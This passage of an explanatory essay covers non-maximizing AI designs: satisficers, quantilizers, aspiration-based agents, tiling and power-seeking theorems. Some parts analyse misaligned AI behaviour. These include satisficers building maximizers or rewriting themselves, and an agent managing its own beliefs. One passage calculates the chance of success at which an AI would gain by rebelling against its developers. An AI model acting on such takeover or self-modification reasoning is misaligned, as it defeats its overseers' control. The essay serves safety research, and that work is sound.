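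Armstrong himself came to think that the usual definition of a satisficer leaves too much open. *Defining a limited satisficer* contrasts the formal agent, which has only a utility function and a threshold, with the agent many people imagine, which makes as little effort and disturbs the world as little as it can. Many pathological kinds of behaviour fit the formal definition. A commenter suggested that a well-behaved satisficer would consider its options roughly in order of effort and harmful side effects. To keep a room at the right brightness, it would consider adjusting the curtains very early, launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get that far. This might not keep the agent from rewriting itself, since a machine used to editing its own code could do so with little effort. Armstrong's requirements include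 one aimed at this problem, that a satisficer should not effectively help a maximizer of the same utility function.

That requirement would also cover satisficers that can't edit their own code. Such an agent could still build a maximizer, and one of Armstrong's readers thought this would often be a simple and effective way to get enough of something. The new machine might keep gathering resources after its maker was satisfied. Another reader answered that a satisficer might prefer to make modest demands, because trying to take over the world would arouse opposition. That opposition would deter the satisficer only if it were likely to push the satisficer's expected utility below the threshold.

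Other readers tried to change the definition. One suggested requiring that the agent never let its expected utility fall below the threshold in future. The reply was that the agent would then blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it had enough, since its expectation can't fall if no new information arrives. Another suggested writing the agent's contentment into its utility function, but Armstrong answered that such an agent, like the capped one in the paperclip case, is already a maximizer. The reader accepted this and agreed that satisficers either are maximizers or quickly become them. But the argument doesn't show that every satisficer becomes a maximizer, because one that can reach its threshold by ordinary means may never change.

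### A ceiling as well as a floor

A satisficer may become a maximizer because its rule sets a minimum but no maximum. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, Armstrong describes an agent whose rule sets both. It aims for an expected value of U between 4 and 6, and anything outside that range is a failure.

The agent has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. Someone will remove one of them at random, and the agent must then choose between the other two. It therefore needs a policy for three possible pairs, and since each pair allows two choices, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. Each pair is equally likely, so the expected value of a policy is the average of its three choices:

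| From 0 and 5 | From 5 and 10 | From 0 and 10 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | **5** |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6.67 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | **5** |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 8.33 |

Only two policies are worth between 4 and 6, and both are intransitive. One chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. The other reverses all three choices. A maximizer that ranks the three actions by any utility function, without ties, must follow one of the other six policies, all of which fall outside that range. If it were indifferent between all three actions, it might follow a successful policy, but it would be just as willing to follow the one worth 8.33. So this agent has a reason not to become a maximizer. A money pump could exploit its circular choices through a series of trades, but here the agent makes only one choice.

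Armstrong adds that this agent doesn't need to change if it can wait to see which action disappears. It can then take the action worth 5 if that is still available, and otherwise toss a coin between 0 and 10, so its expected value is 5 in every case. But waiting can fail if the actions are worth 0, 4 and 11. If the agent is left with 0 and 4, the most it can get is 4, just outside its range. The two circular policies are again the only ones that succeed, with an expected value of 5, so the agent does better to commit to one of them beforehand.

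This agent doesn't turn into a maximizer, but it isn't reflectively stable. In the comments, Armstrong calls the design highly unstable and expects it to turn into something else very quickly. The ceiling doesn't make the agent safe, because it could get an expected value of 5 by tossing a coin and, if it lands heads, building a maximizer that is certain to achieve 10. The agent could also manage its own beliefs. If it wants to stay about 50% confident of something, it has a reason not to watch a video that would settle the matter. The next section covers more careful ways of aiming at a target.

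### Trusting a successor

Armstrong's examples are small enough to check by hand. A more general theory would identify which kinds of agent want their later selves to be like them. Researchers call this "tiling", because the agent's properties repeat over time like tiles across a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that a set of properties tiles if an agent with them is not motivated to change them.

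Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff began this work in 2013 with agents that act when they can formally prove that an action meets some criterion. A criterion such as "at least 9 paperclips" tests whether an action is good enough, not whether it is the best, so an agent using it works more like a satisficer than a maximizer.

Suppose the agent wants to build a successor that uses the same test and the same axioms. It knows that the successor will act only if the successor can prove that its action yields 9 paperclips. To approve the plan without checking every future action itself, the agent has to prove that whatever its axioms prove about paperclips is true. Löb's theorem in logic prevents this. A system of the relevant kind can prove that S is true if S is provable from its axioms only when it can already prove S. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this problem the Löbian obstacle.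 Because of it, even an agent with a clear standard of "enough" may be unable to approve a copy of itself. This gives the agent no reason to start maximizing, since a maximizer that relied on the same kind of proof would have the same difficulty.

Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem doesn't apply in the same way to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues build on this, although their results are sketches and concern maximizers. Their simplest result is about an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance, settling what it will do in response to anything it might observe. The proof goes as follows:

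1. Take any policy that involves the agent rewriting itself.
2. There is another policy with exactly the same outward behaviour and no rewriting.
3. Assume that the world is fair, meaning that the agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks.
4. The two policies then have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

The same argument applies to a satisficer that chooses a whole policy in advance, a case the paper doesn't discuss. If a policy that includes rewriting meets the threshold, so does its counterpart without rewriting, so the satisficer never needs to rewrite itself. But because both policies meet the threshold, the satisficer's rule doesn't favour the one without rewriting. That policy may also behave just like a maximizer's.

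Demski and colleagues find their result unsatisfying, because an agent that makes all its decisions in one calculation has no later self to trust. Real agents have to do new thinking as they go. Agents that decide one step at a time can run into difficulties like Sally's. Suppose you offer an agent a red and a green button, erase its memory, and make the offer again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again and probably end up with $5. It would do better to become an agent that decides both presses together and chooses green. To prove that an agent deciding step by step does not want to change, Demski and colleagues have to assume that it never faces such problems.

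### A small margin that grows

An agent that accepts slightly less than the best could also get worse at pursuing its goal. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study an agent that starts out ε-optimal, meaning that the value it achieves is within ε of the best achievable. The agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step, so the most value it can get from any point on is 1/(1 − γ). At each step it also chooses which policy to use at the next one, so it can rewrite itself completely.

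In 2016, Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved that a perfect maximizer loses nothing by having this freedom, provided that it foresees the consequences of changing itself and judges them by its current utility function. An epsilon-optimal agent can lose a great deal. At step t, its expected utility from then on can be lower than under its original policy by up to

min( ε / γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ) ).

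The reason is that a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ when the agent looks ahead from the start. It will put up with a loss of ε from that point of view, so it will put up with a later loss of ε / γ^(t−1). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the largest possible value is 10, so the agent begins within a tenth of one percent of the best. The limit on its losses then grows as follows:

| Step | Most it can lose from then on |
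|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10, which is everything |

With less discounting, the growth is slower. If γ is 0.99, it takes more than 900 steps before the agent can lose everything.

An agent that can't rewrite itself and stays within 0.01 of the best at every step can never lose more than 0.01. The possible loss also doesn't grow over time for a perfect maximizer whose knowledge is slightly wrong. If its utility function is off by up to 0.01 at each step, the most it can lose is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2, at both step 1 and step 67, because it never accepts a change that looks worse to it. Tětek and colleagues treat the margin as a limit on the agent's errors, but the calculation is the same for an agent that deliberately settles for 99.9% of the best. Such an agent can use its whole margin to rewrite itself into one that later does nothing useful.

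These figures are for the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent would do this badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that no human corrects it. They also doubt that knowing about its own imperfection would help the agent much, because its reasoning about that would be imperfect too. Even if the decline is rare, an agent that is almost optimal today is not guaranteed to remain so.

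### Seeking power without maximizing

A satisficer might be dangerous without becoming a maximizer or building one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, illustrates the problem with a simplified version of Pac-Man that has three possible endings. Either a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he escapes and ends up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is worth 10 in two of the six possible orders, so a maximizer dies in those two and survives in the other four.

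A satisficer that has a threshold of 5 and picks at random among the endings that pass would die as often as the maximizer, one time in three on average. In four of the six orders, death is worth 10 or 5, and the satisficer chooses it half the time. In the other two, it never chooses death. An agent that ignored utilities and picked an ending at random would also die one time in three. All three agents usually survive because two of the three endings require survival.

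Turner and Tadepalli prove a general result about "retargetable" decision rules. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. A rule is retargetable from A to B if, whenever a goal makes the agent more likely to choose from A than from B, there are n distinct ways to rearrange that goal's utilities that make the agent more likely to choose from B. For any such rule, at least n times as many goals favour B as favour A in every family of rearranged goals. Any rule that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, including satisficing, is retargetable if B is large enough to contain n copies of A. An agent that stays switched on and has plenty of resources can bring about more outcomes than one that doesn't, so B will often be the set of outcomes that require power.

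The result applies to agents that choose between final outcomes, not between single movements. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. The agent must also be capable enough to reach the outcomes in B. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, DQN, an early learning program, never got out of the first room, so changing its rewards could not have made it go anywhere else. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning methods are more retargetable. If so, the tendency to seek power would grow as AI improves.

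The theorem is about how many goals favour an option, though, and not about which goals a real agent is likely to have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection to an earlier theorem about maximizers, which Turner and Tadepalli's work extends. An agent whose values favour being shut down will shut down, however many rearrangements of its values would favour staying on. Thorstad also imagines designers replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting method, most goals would favour going to Dreamland, and designers would have an easy way to make AI safe. But if a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do.

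He adds that "power" in these theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales may seek power in this sense, which is very different from being willing to disempower humanity.

The objections seem at least as strong when the agent is a satisficer. A satisficer picks power-seeking plans as often as the theorem suggests only if it ignores how hard each acceptable outcome is to reach. One that considers easy plans first will probably make its nine paperclips and stop. Still, Turner and Tadepalli's result suggests that a threshold alone isn't enough to keep an agent harmless, because the threshold doesn't steer the agent towards easy plans.

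### Wants that are cheap to satisfy

People may be able to influence whether an agent remains content. One proposal under discussion in 2026 is that AI developers should give their systems whatever the systems want, if the developers give up little by doing so. Suppose an AI has picked up an unintended desire for high scores during training. The developers could promise it a score of 0.99 out of 1 on every task, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. An AI that tried to seize control would get 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.

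Say the AI is 90% sure that the developers will keep their promise of a 0.99 score. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 to it, so it gains by rebelling only if its chance of success is above 89.1%. If the developers had promised a score of only 0.2, it would gain by rebelling with any chance above 18%.

This AI is a maximizer with a bounded utility function, not a satisficer, and it could turn on the developers without any change in its goals or its way of choosing. The risk of failure restrains it. That risk shrinks as AI systems become more capable, and an AI that was 95% sure of success would do better to rebel, even though it was already getting nearly everything it wanted. The developers could raise the chance of success needed to make rebellion the better choice by making their promises more believable, but never above 99% with this offer.

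The arrangement could also fail earlier. The AI might have a second, more ambitious goal that can't be satisfied so easily, and that goal might influence its behavior more once its scores were secure. Or the developers might find that a contented AI doesn't work as hard, and train it to work harder. That training could make it no longer content with a score of 0.99.

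## How can an agent be designed to aim below the maximum?

People who design agents to aim below the maximum mostly do it for safety. A designer can rarely write down everything she cares about, so the objective she gives a machine is only a proxy for what she wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a machine whose objective covers only some of the things its user cares about, in a world with limited resources. It argues that under certain conditions, a machine that keeps increasing such a proxy will eventually make the user worse off, because it takes resources away from whatever the proxy leaves out.

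Suppose a factory owner has 100 workers, of whom p make paperclips and the rest keep the factory safe. Her true utility is √p + √(100 − p), but she tells a machine only to raise p. At the start, 20 workers make paperclips.

| Workers making paperclips (the proxy) | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's true utility | 13.4 | 14.1 | 13.4 | 12.6 | 10 |

The machine helps her until it has divided the workers evenly, and after that it harms her. If it maximizes the proxy, she ends up much worse off than when she started. Aiming below the maximum helps only if somebody chooses the target well, because a target of 50 would have served her best, but a target of 90 would still have left her worse off than before.

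Learning programs have exploited proxies in similar ways. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that got a high score in a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to hit the same boost instead of finishing the race. In other experiments, simulated creatures that were supposed to walk fast evolved large legs and fell over.

Designs meant to prevent this also help answer whether a general agent can choose less than the best outcome. The agent that usually acts like AIXI and otherwise chooses the worst action already proves in theory that one can, but a design that does useful work would be more convincing.

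### Hitting a target on average

The most fully worked-out design is in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (2024), a series of posts by Heitzig and several collaborators. The agent tracks a quantity, such as the household's stock of apples, and has a target E for it. It must make the expected total equal exactly E. The design doesn't assume that more of the quantity is better, so the quantity could also be a temperature.

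The agent has a model of its task, with finitely many states and known probabilities for what each action leads to. It can never return to a state it has left. Before acting, it works backwards from the end and calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could still get from each state and each action. The range between these two totals is the feasibility interval of that state or action.

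The agent can meet its target exactly if and only if the target lies in the interval of the starting state. No policy can average more than the highest value or less than the lowest, so a target outside the interval is hopeless. For a target inside it, the agent can calculate

p = (E − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

and then follow the maximizing policy with probability p and the minimizing policy otherwise. Its average is exactly E.

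This proves the theorem but describes a terrible agent. If you told it to return the Earth to its pre-industrial temperature, it might toss a weighted coin between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. Heitzig and his collaborators therefore use a different procedure, which lets the agent take moderate actions:

1. Give each action its own target. This is E if E lies in the action's interval, and otherwise the nearest end of that interval.
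2. Pick one action whose target is at most E and one whose target is at least E. Any such pair will do.
3. Work out how likely the higher action must be for the two targets to average E.
4. Choose between the two actions with that probability, and see which state results.
5. Pass the target on. If the chosen action's target was a quarter of the way up its interval, the new target is a quarter of the way up the new state's interval.

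The agent repeats these steps until the task is over. The procedure meets the target because neither choosing randomly between the two actions nor passing the target on to the next state changes the average. Step 3 guarantees this for the random choice. It holds for step 5 because each end of an action's interval is the average of the corresponding ends for the states it may lead to, plus the agent's gain along the way. For example, points a quarter of the way up those states' intervals average out, with the gain included, to the point a quarter of the way up the action's interval. The full proof applies this reasoning to the last step of the task, then works backwards one step at a time.

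### Shopping for apples

In one of the project's examples, a household robot can stay at home or go out to buy apples. If it walks, it is sure to reach the market, where it can buy one or two packs of three. If it takes public transport, it has a two-in-three chance of arriving before the market closes and otherwise comes home with nothing. Suppose its target is 2.5 apples.

| Action | Lowest expected number | Highest expected number | The action's own target |
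|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot could get anything from 0 to 6 apples on average, so 2.5 is feasible. If it picks staying at home and walking as its pair, it walks to buy one pack of three with a probability of 5/6, which gives it 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 apples on average.

If the robot instead picks staying at home and public transport as its two options, it takes public transport for certain, because that action's target is already 2.5, a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. If it reaches the market, its new target is therefore a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, which is 3.75. It buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs with probability 1/4. Since it reaches the market two times in three, it again averages 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

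The theorem guarantees only the average, and the robot never brings home exactly 2.5 apples on any one trip. An average is good enough for a weekly errand, where surpluses and shortfalls tend to cancel out, but it is less reassuring for a task the robot will do only once.

Whether the robot chooses less than the maximum depends on whose utility function we use. If its designer assigns a function on which every extra apple is better, the robot turns down a plan worth 6, which it has already calculated, for one worth 2.5, so ignorance can't explain its choice. But the robot stores no such function, only a count of apples and a target, so it has no maximum of its own to fall below. The design is a better example of a competent agent that doesn't maximize than of one that chooses an outcome it values less than another.

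### Using the freedom to be careful

A target leaves an agent many policies to choose from, while a goal of maximizing something usually leaves only one, or a few equivalent ones. Heitzig wants the agent to use this freedom to act safely, but simple rules based only on the next step can backfire. In another example, an agent has a week to come home with 14 apples, and can harvest or eat up to six a day. When it followed a rule to keep its targets away from the ends of their intervals, it harvested the maximum on each of the first two days. When it followed a rule to avoid extreme daily amounts, it did nothing for four days and then had to harvest the maximum on the last two.

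A more far-sighted rule measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it tried. An agent that keeps this number low avoids positions from which a malfunction could cause chaos. Heitzig warns against strictly minimizing any such measure, because a list of safety rules may leave something out, and an agent that optimized the list would repeat the mistake the design is meant to avoid. He would rather have the agent favour safer actions while still choosing partly at random. He also recommends replacing the exact target with a range, because few policies hit an exact number and those that do may be unusual in other ways.

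*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the algorithm to several quantities at once. A user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most a euro each. The target is a region instead of a number. It must be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

The combinations an agent can achieve also form a region, but its shape may be very complicated, so Dima and colleagues avoid computing it. For d quantities, they choose d + 1 reference policies and use a simple shape whose corners are those policies' expected totals. With two quantities, this is a triangle. The agent can reach any point inside the triangle by mixing the three policies, so it can meet the target if the triangle and the target region overlap. At each step, the agent moves the target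 region into the next triangle, shrinking the region if necessary. It can still pick any action, as long as it gives other actions enough probability to balance that one.

Aiming at a target takes more computation than maximizing, but not so much more that a capable agent couldn't do it. Preparing for a task takes work proportional to the number of transitions in the model, meaning combinations of a state, an action and a next state. After that, the work at each step is proportional to the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of states. For a target region with a shape as simple as the triangle, this work grows no faster than the fourth power of d. Dima and colleagues could not prove how many policies the agent has to try before it finds suitable ones, but in their simulations the number grew roughly in proportion to d. If the policies' results were scattered evenly in all directions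 around the target, the average would be 2d + 1, or seven for three quantities. Each try takes one pass through the model, the same as an ordinary planner needs to maximize a single quantity.

The algorithm also behaves differently from the satisficers that Armstrong expected to turn into maximizers. If the target range extends up to the maximum, the agent starts out as a satisficer. As it shrinks the range from step to step, the top may drop below the maximum, and the agent then avoids maximizing more often than a satisficer would. Shrinking the range doesn't prevent the agent from building a maximizer, a problem that Heitzig and his collaborators leave outside the scope of their project.

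### Quantilizers

A quantilizer has a stored utility function on which more is better, but its design limits how far it can go to get more. Jessica Taylor came up with the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of what can go wrong without such a limit, in which a maximizer has to make money on the stock market and does so without taking into account whether it might accidentally cause a crash.

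A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, such as the probability that a person in its place would choose each action. It ranks the actions by its utility function U and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities:

Q(a) = D(a)/q for actions above the cut-off, and 0 for actions below it.

An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. Suppose a factory's human managers choose among four plans. U measures the number of paperclips and leaves out a cost the owner cares about.

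| Plan | Paperclips | Hidden cost | Human managers | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory as usual | 10 | 0 | 60% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Add an overtime shift | 12 | 0 | 30% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Buy better wire | 15 | 0 | 9% | 18% | 90% | 0 |
| Melt down parked cars | 30 | 500 | 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% |
| **Expected paperclips** | | | 11.25 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 30 |
| **Expected hidden cost** | | | 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 |

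A quantilizer never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If the hidden cost c(a) of an action is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under Q = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) · c(a) / q.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can therefore cause, on average, at most ten times as much hidden harm as the managers do. This bound holds even if nobody knows which action causes the harm.

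Taylor proved that no other rule offers a better guarantee. If a rule is more than 1/q times as likely as people are to take some action, that action may carry all of the hidden cost. Among the rules that stay within this limit, the quantilizer gets the highest expected U. The reference page *Quantilization* lists her post *Quantilizers maximize expected utility subject to a conservative cost constraint*, whose title states this result.

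This is roughly why Heitzig counts quantilizers as soft optimizers. They still try to score highly on a proxy utility function, whereas his own agents do without one. The description is fair, since a quantilizer picks the highest-scoring way of randomizing that its constraint allows. But it often takes an action other than the one it ranks highest. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer in the factory ranks melting cars first but buys better wire nine times out of ten. If the utility function stored in it counts as its own, the quantilizer is a clearer case of sub-maximal choice than the apple-buying robot.

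Making a quantilizer general is harder, because the inequality that limits its harm also limits its success. If people succeed at a task one time in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 succeeds at most one time in a hundred. To succeed almost every time, it would need a q of about 0.001, and the bound on hidden harm would then be a thousand times the human average. So a quantilizer could be reliably good at things people rarely manage only by giving up most of its protection against hidden harm. It can also never do anything that has no chance of happening under the base distribution.

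The bound also assumes that U leaves out only bad things. Suppose that running the factory as usual has a large hidden benefit, such as keeping people in work. This could offset the harm done by the few managers who melt cars, so that the managers' average hidden harm is zero. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer never runs the factory as usual, so it loses the benefit and melts cars ten times as often as the managers do. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of people offers any guarantee. If they can be arbitrarily good but there is a limit to how bad they can be, either imitating or maximizing offers a better guarantee than quantilizing.

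Carey also tested quantilizers on three games, giving the programs a proxy score that differed from the true one. In Mountain Car, the proxy was how far to the right the car had moved, and a program that maximized it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In Hopper, the proxy was how far a simulated robot leaned forward, and the maximizer leaned until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever.

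Quantilizers that had learned from human play got higher true scores than the maximizers in all three games. But a program that simply imitated all the human play did somewhat better than the quantilizers in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. A quantilizer clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball. So these results support not maximizing a bad proxy, but they give little reason to quantilize when you could imitate. It is also unclear how to go beyond small games like these, and a reply on the newsletter of the research group Forethought describes how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

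### Learning when to be satisfied

Some satisficing agents start with neither a model of the world nor human examples. They face a row of slot machines, called arms, each of which pays out either 1, with some unknown probability, or nothing. A satisficing program looks for an arm whose average payout reaches a satisfaction level S, whereas an ordinary learning program tries to collect as much as it can.

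Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, describe SAT-UCB, a program of this kind that Michel and Ortner designed. If any arm's average so far is at least S, SAT-UCB chooses among the arms that reach S. If none does, it explores with UCB, a standard method that adds a bonus to each arm's average, with larger bonuses for arms it has tried less often, and takes the arm with the highest sum.

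Shinriki and colleagues study another rule, Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS), which scores each arm as

score = (the arm's share of all trials so far) × (its average payout − S)

and takes the arm with the highest score. Suppose that after 100 trials, arm A has paid 0.5 on average over 90 trials and arm B has paid 0.7 over 10. If S is 0.45, A scores 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and B scores 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. RS stays with A although B has the better record, and as long as A keeps paying about 0.5, it will never go back to B. If S is 0.8, neither arm is good enough. A scores −0.27 and B scores −0.01, so RS tries B, the arm it knows less about.

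With the lower S, RS chooses A even though its own running averages rank B higher. After only ten trials, a cautious agent might doubt B, but RS doesn't calculate that uncertainty. It stays with A because A is satisfactory and familiar.

RS works badly when no arm can reach S. Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight arms that had random payout probabilities, and set S to 1. RS never settled on an arm, and its regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best arm, grew at a constant rate.

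This is because RS chooses as if it estimated each arm's payout by averaging S and the arm's actual record, with more weight on S the smaller the arm's share of trials. When RS neglects an arm, its estimate for that arm drifts back towards S, even though the program has discarded no data. In one simulation with S set to 0.6, RS abandoned an arm that paid out only 20% of the time, and its estimate for that arm gradually returned to 0.6. If S is out of reach, RS always rates the arms it has neglected as closer to satisfactory than the ones it has been using, so it keeps switching.

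Shinriki and colleagues therefore had the program lower its satisfaction level as evidence came in. With S starting at 1, its regret fell below that of SAT-UCB+, an improved version of SAT-UCB. But their formula never lowers the level below the best average seen so far, and brings it closer to that average as evidence builds up, so the program ends up behaving much like a maximizer. The best theoretical result for RS has the same limitation. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that its regret stays finite if S lies between the payouts of the best arm and the second best, but in that case only the best arm is good enough. Regret measures how far a program falls short of always choosing the best arm, so a program that settled for A would score badly however well it served its user.

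### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, consider a far more general agent than one that plays slot machines. It is a version of AIXI that can learn in any environment a computer could simulate. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible that it will receive a reward of −L, where L is a large number. Once it is used to high rewards, it avoids trying new things because the possible loss is much larger than any possible gain.

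The agent hands control to a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, whenever the best reward it can expect falls to −1 or below. Suppose L is 99, and the agent thinks it will get either a reward of 1 at every step from now on or −99 at every step. It gives up control once the chance of −99 reaches 2%, because 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−99) = −1. It also hands over control at random times so that it can learn from what the mentor does. The chance of a random handover at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million.

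Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. They also prove that if a short program can recognize an event and L is large enough, the agent never brings about that event on its own initiative until a mentor has done so. This is because AIXI gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, including the hypothesis that disaster will strike as soon as the event first occurs.

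When a mentor is in control, the agent may take an action that it ranks below another. The rest of the time, it maximizes expected reward, restrained only by its belief that −L is possible. The design is therefore weak evidence that a general agent can settle for a good enough outcome, but it illustrates how a designer can make an agent cautious by changing what the agent believes is possible rather than how it chooses.

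The caution also makes the agent less general. It can't tell good novelties from bad ones, so it may be unable to achieve a superhuman result that none of its mentors could achieve. No computer can run it exactly. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that it might build a successor without this caution.

### Objections to these designs

Most of these agents still compute maxima. Heitzig's robot has to calculate the most apples it could get before it can aim lower, and Dima and colleagues find each of their reference policies by maximizing something. This raises a reasonable safety concern, because a robot that has worked out the maximizing plan might need only a small fault or program change to carry it out. But it also supports the view that a capable agent can choose less than the maximum, because an agent that has found the maximum and aims lower hasn't merely missed something better.

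A more serious objection is that researchers have shown these designs to work only in small or idealized settings. The guarantee for Heitzig's robot holds only if its model of the world is correct. The evidence for quantilizers and satisficing learners comes from games and slot machines, and Golden Handcuffs has not been built. Heitzig hopes to get generality from the world model, which he keeps separate from a hard-coded decision rule. That seems possible in principle, because the rule uses only the kind of predictions a maximizer would also need. But his approach rules out using a single large neural network that learns for itself how to decide, and nobody has yet combined his decision rule with a world model good enough for a general agent.

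Finally, a capable agent can do a lot of harm in pursuit of a modest goal if it is the wrong goal. An agent asked to lower the global temperature to a particular value might hit its target exactly by blocking out sunlight, and ruin harvests as a result. The designer can add more conditions. In one of the project's own examples, the goal for an agent that is only supposed to buy apples specifies how many it should end up with and also requires at least a 95% chance that eight billion people will still be alive afterwards. But then the designer again has to think of everything she cares about, which is the problem that made maximizing dangerous.

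## What have experiments on AI systems found, and what would test the claim?

The designer of a satisficing robot can read its rule of choice in the code. Nobody wrote down the rule that a person or a trained neural network follows, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour, which is hard because a satisficer can behave exactly like a maximizer.

### Why choices alone don't identify a satisficer

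*A model of choice from lists*, by the economists Rubinstein and Salant (2006), studies agents that see their options in a certain order. Its satisficer takes the first option on the list that reaches its threshold, or the last option if none does. For example, if the threshold is 12 paperclips and the list is A (worth 9), D (12), C (15), B (9), the satisficer takes D.

If the list is split in half, the satisficer takes D from the first half and C from the second, then takes D again from the list "D, C". Its rule has a property that Rubinstein and Salant call partition independence, which means that choosing from the parts and then among the winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole list. They prove that a rule has this property exactly when it amounts to maximizing some ranking and settling ties by position. For each group of equally ranked options, the agent must always take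 the first or always take the last.

A satisficer fits this description. It ranks options only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and it takes the first satisfactory option on a list, or the last option if none is satisfactory. Someone who sees only its choices can therefore describe it as maximizing a utility function that assigns 1 to satisfactory options and 0 to all others. Under that function, D is as good as C, and the satisficer never chooses less than the best. Unlike the function that fits any program after the fact, this one also predicts what the agent will choose from new lists.

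Reversing the list helps a little to tell a satisficer from a maximizer. The satisficer switches to C when the list becomes B, C, D, A, while a maximizer of expected paperclips takes C from both lists. But a maximizer that is indifferent between C and D could make the same choices as the satisficer. To distinguish these two, a researcher needs evidence, besides the choices themselves, that the agent values C more than D.

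The researcher also has to know the order in which the agent looked at its options. If that order could be different every time, satisficing can explain any set of choices, because the agent may have had a threshold low enough to accept anything and taken the first option it saw.

### How people stop looking

Caplin, Dean and Martin, in *Search and Satisficing* (2011), solved both problems with an experiment on students at New York University. The students chose among 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written in words as a string of three or seven additions and subtractions. A student started each round with $0 selected and could change the selection at any time during the next two minutes. Only the selection at a random moment, which the student learned afterwards, counted for payment. Students therefore had a reason to switch as soon as they found a larger sum.

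The researchers could rank the options by dollar value without relying on the students' choices, and the provisional selections showed some of what each student had already looked at. Over 1,066 rounds, 68 of the 76 students searched in sequence, moving to larger sums much more consistently than someone switching at random would. They tended to stop once they held a sum above a certain level, estimated at $6.36 for ten complicated sums and up to $15.54 for forty simple ones. A fixed stopping level correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simple and 78% when they were complicated, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

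The students seem to have used a rule of thumb, as Simon thought people do, rather than maximizing after allowing for the effort of search. Caplin and colleagues worked out that an optimal searcher's stopping level would fall as the round went on, because a late discovery was less likely to affect the payment, and would not depend on the number of sums. The students' levels didn't noticeably fall, and they were higher when there were more sums.

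Participants missed the largest sum in 11% of rounds with ten simple sums and 81% of rounds with forty complicated ones. But they switched from a larger sum to a smaller one in only about one round in ten, and those switches may have been arithmetic mistakes. *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011), an eye-tracking study, similarly found that shoppers were good at picking the best of the items they had seen. Their rule for when to stop looking combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

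These experiments are good evidence that people satisfice in Simon's sense, but poor evidence that people knowingly choose less than the best, which is what the necessity claim is about.

### Do language models have a maximum to fall below?

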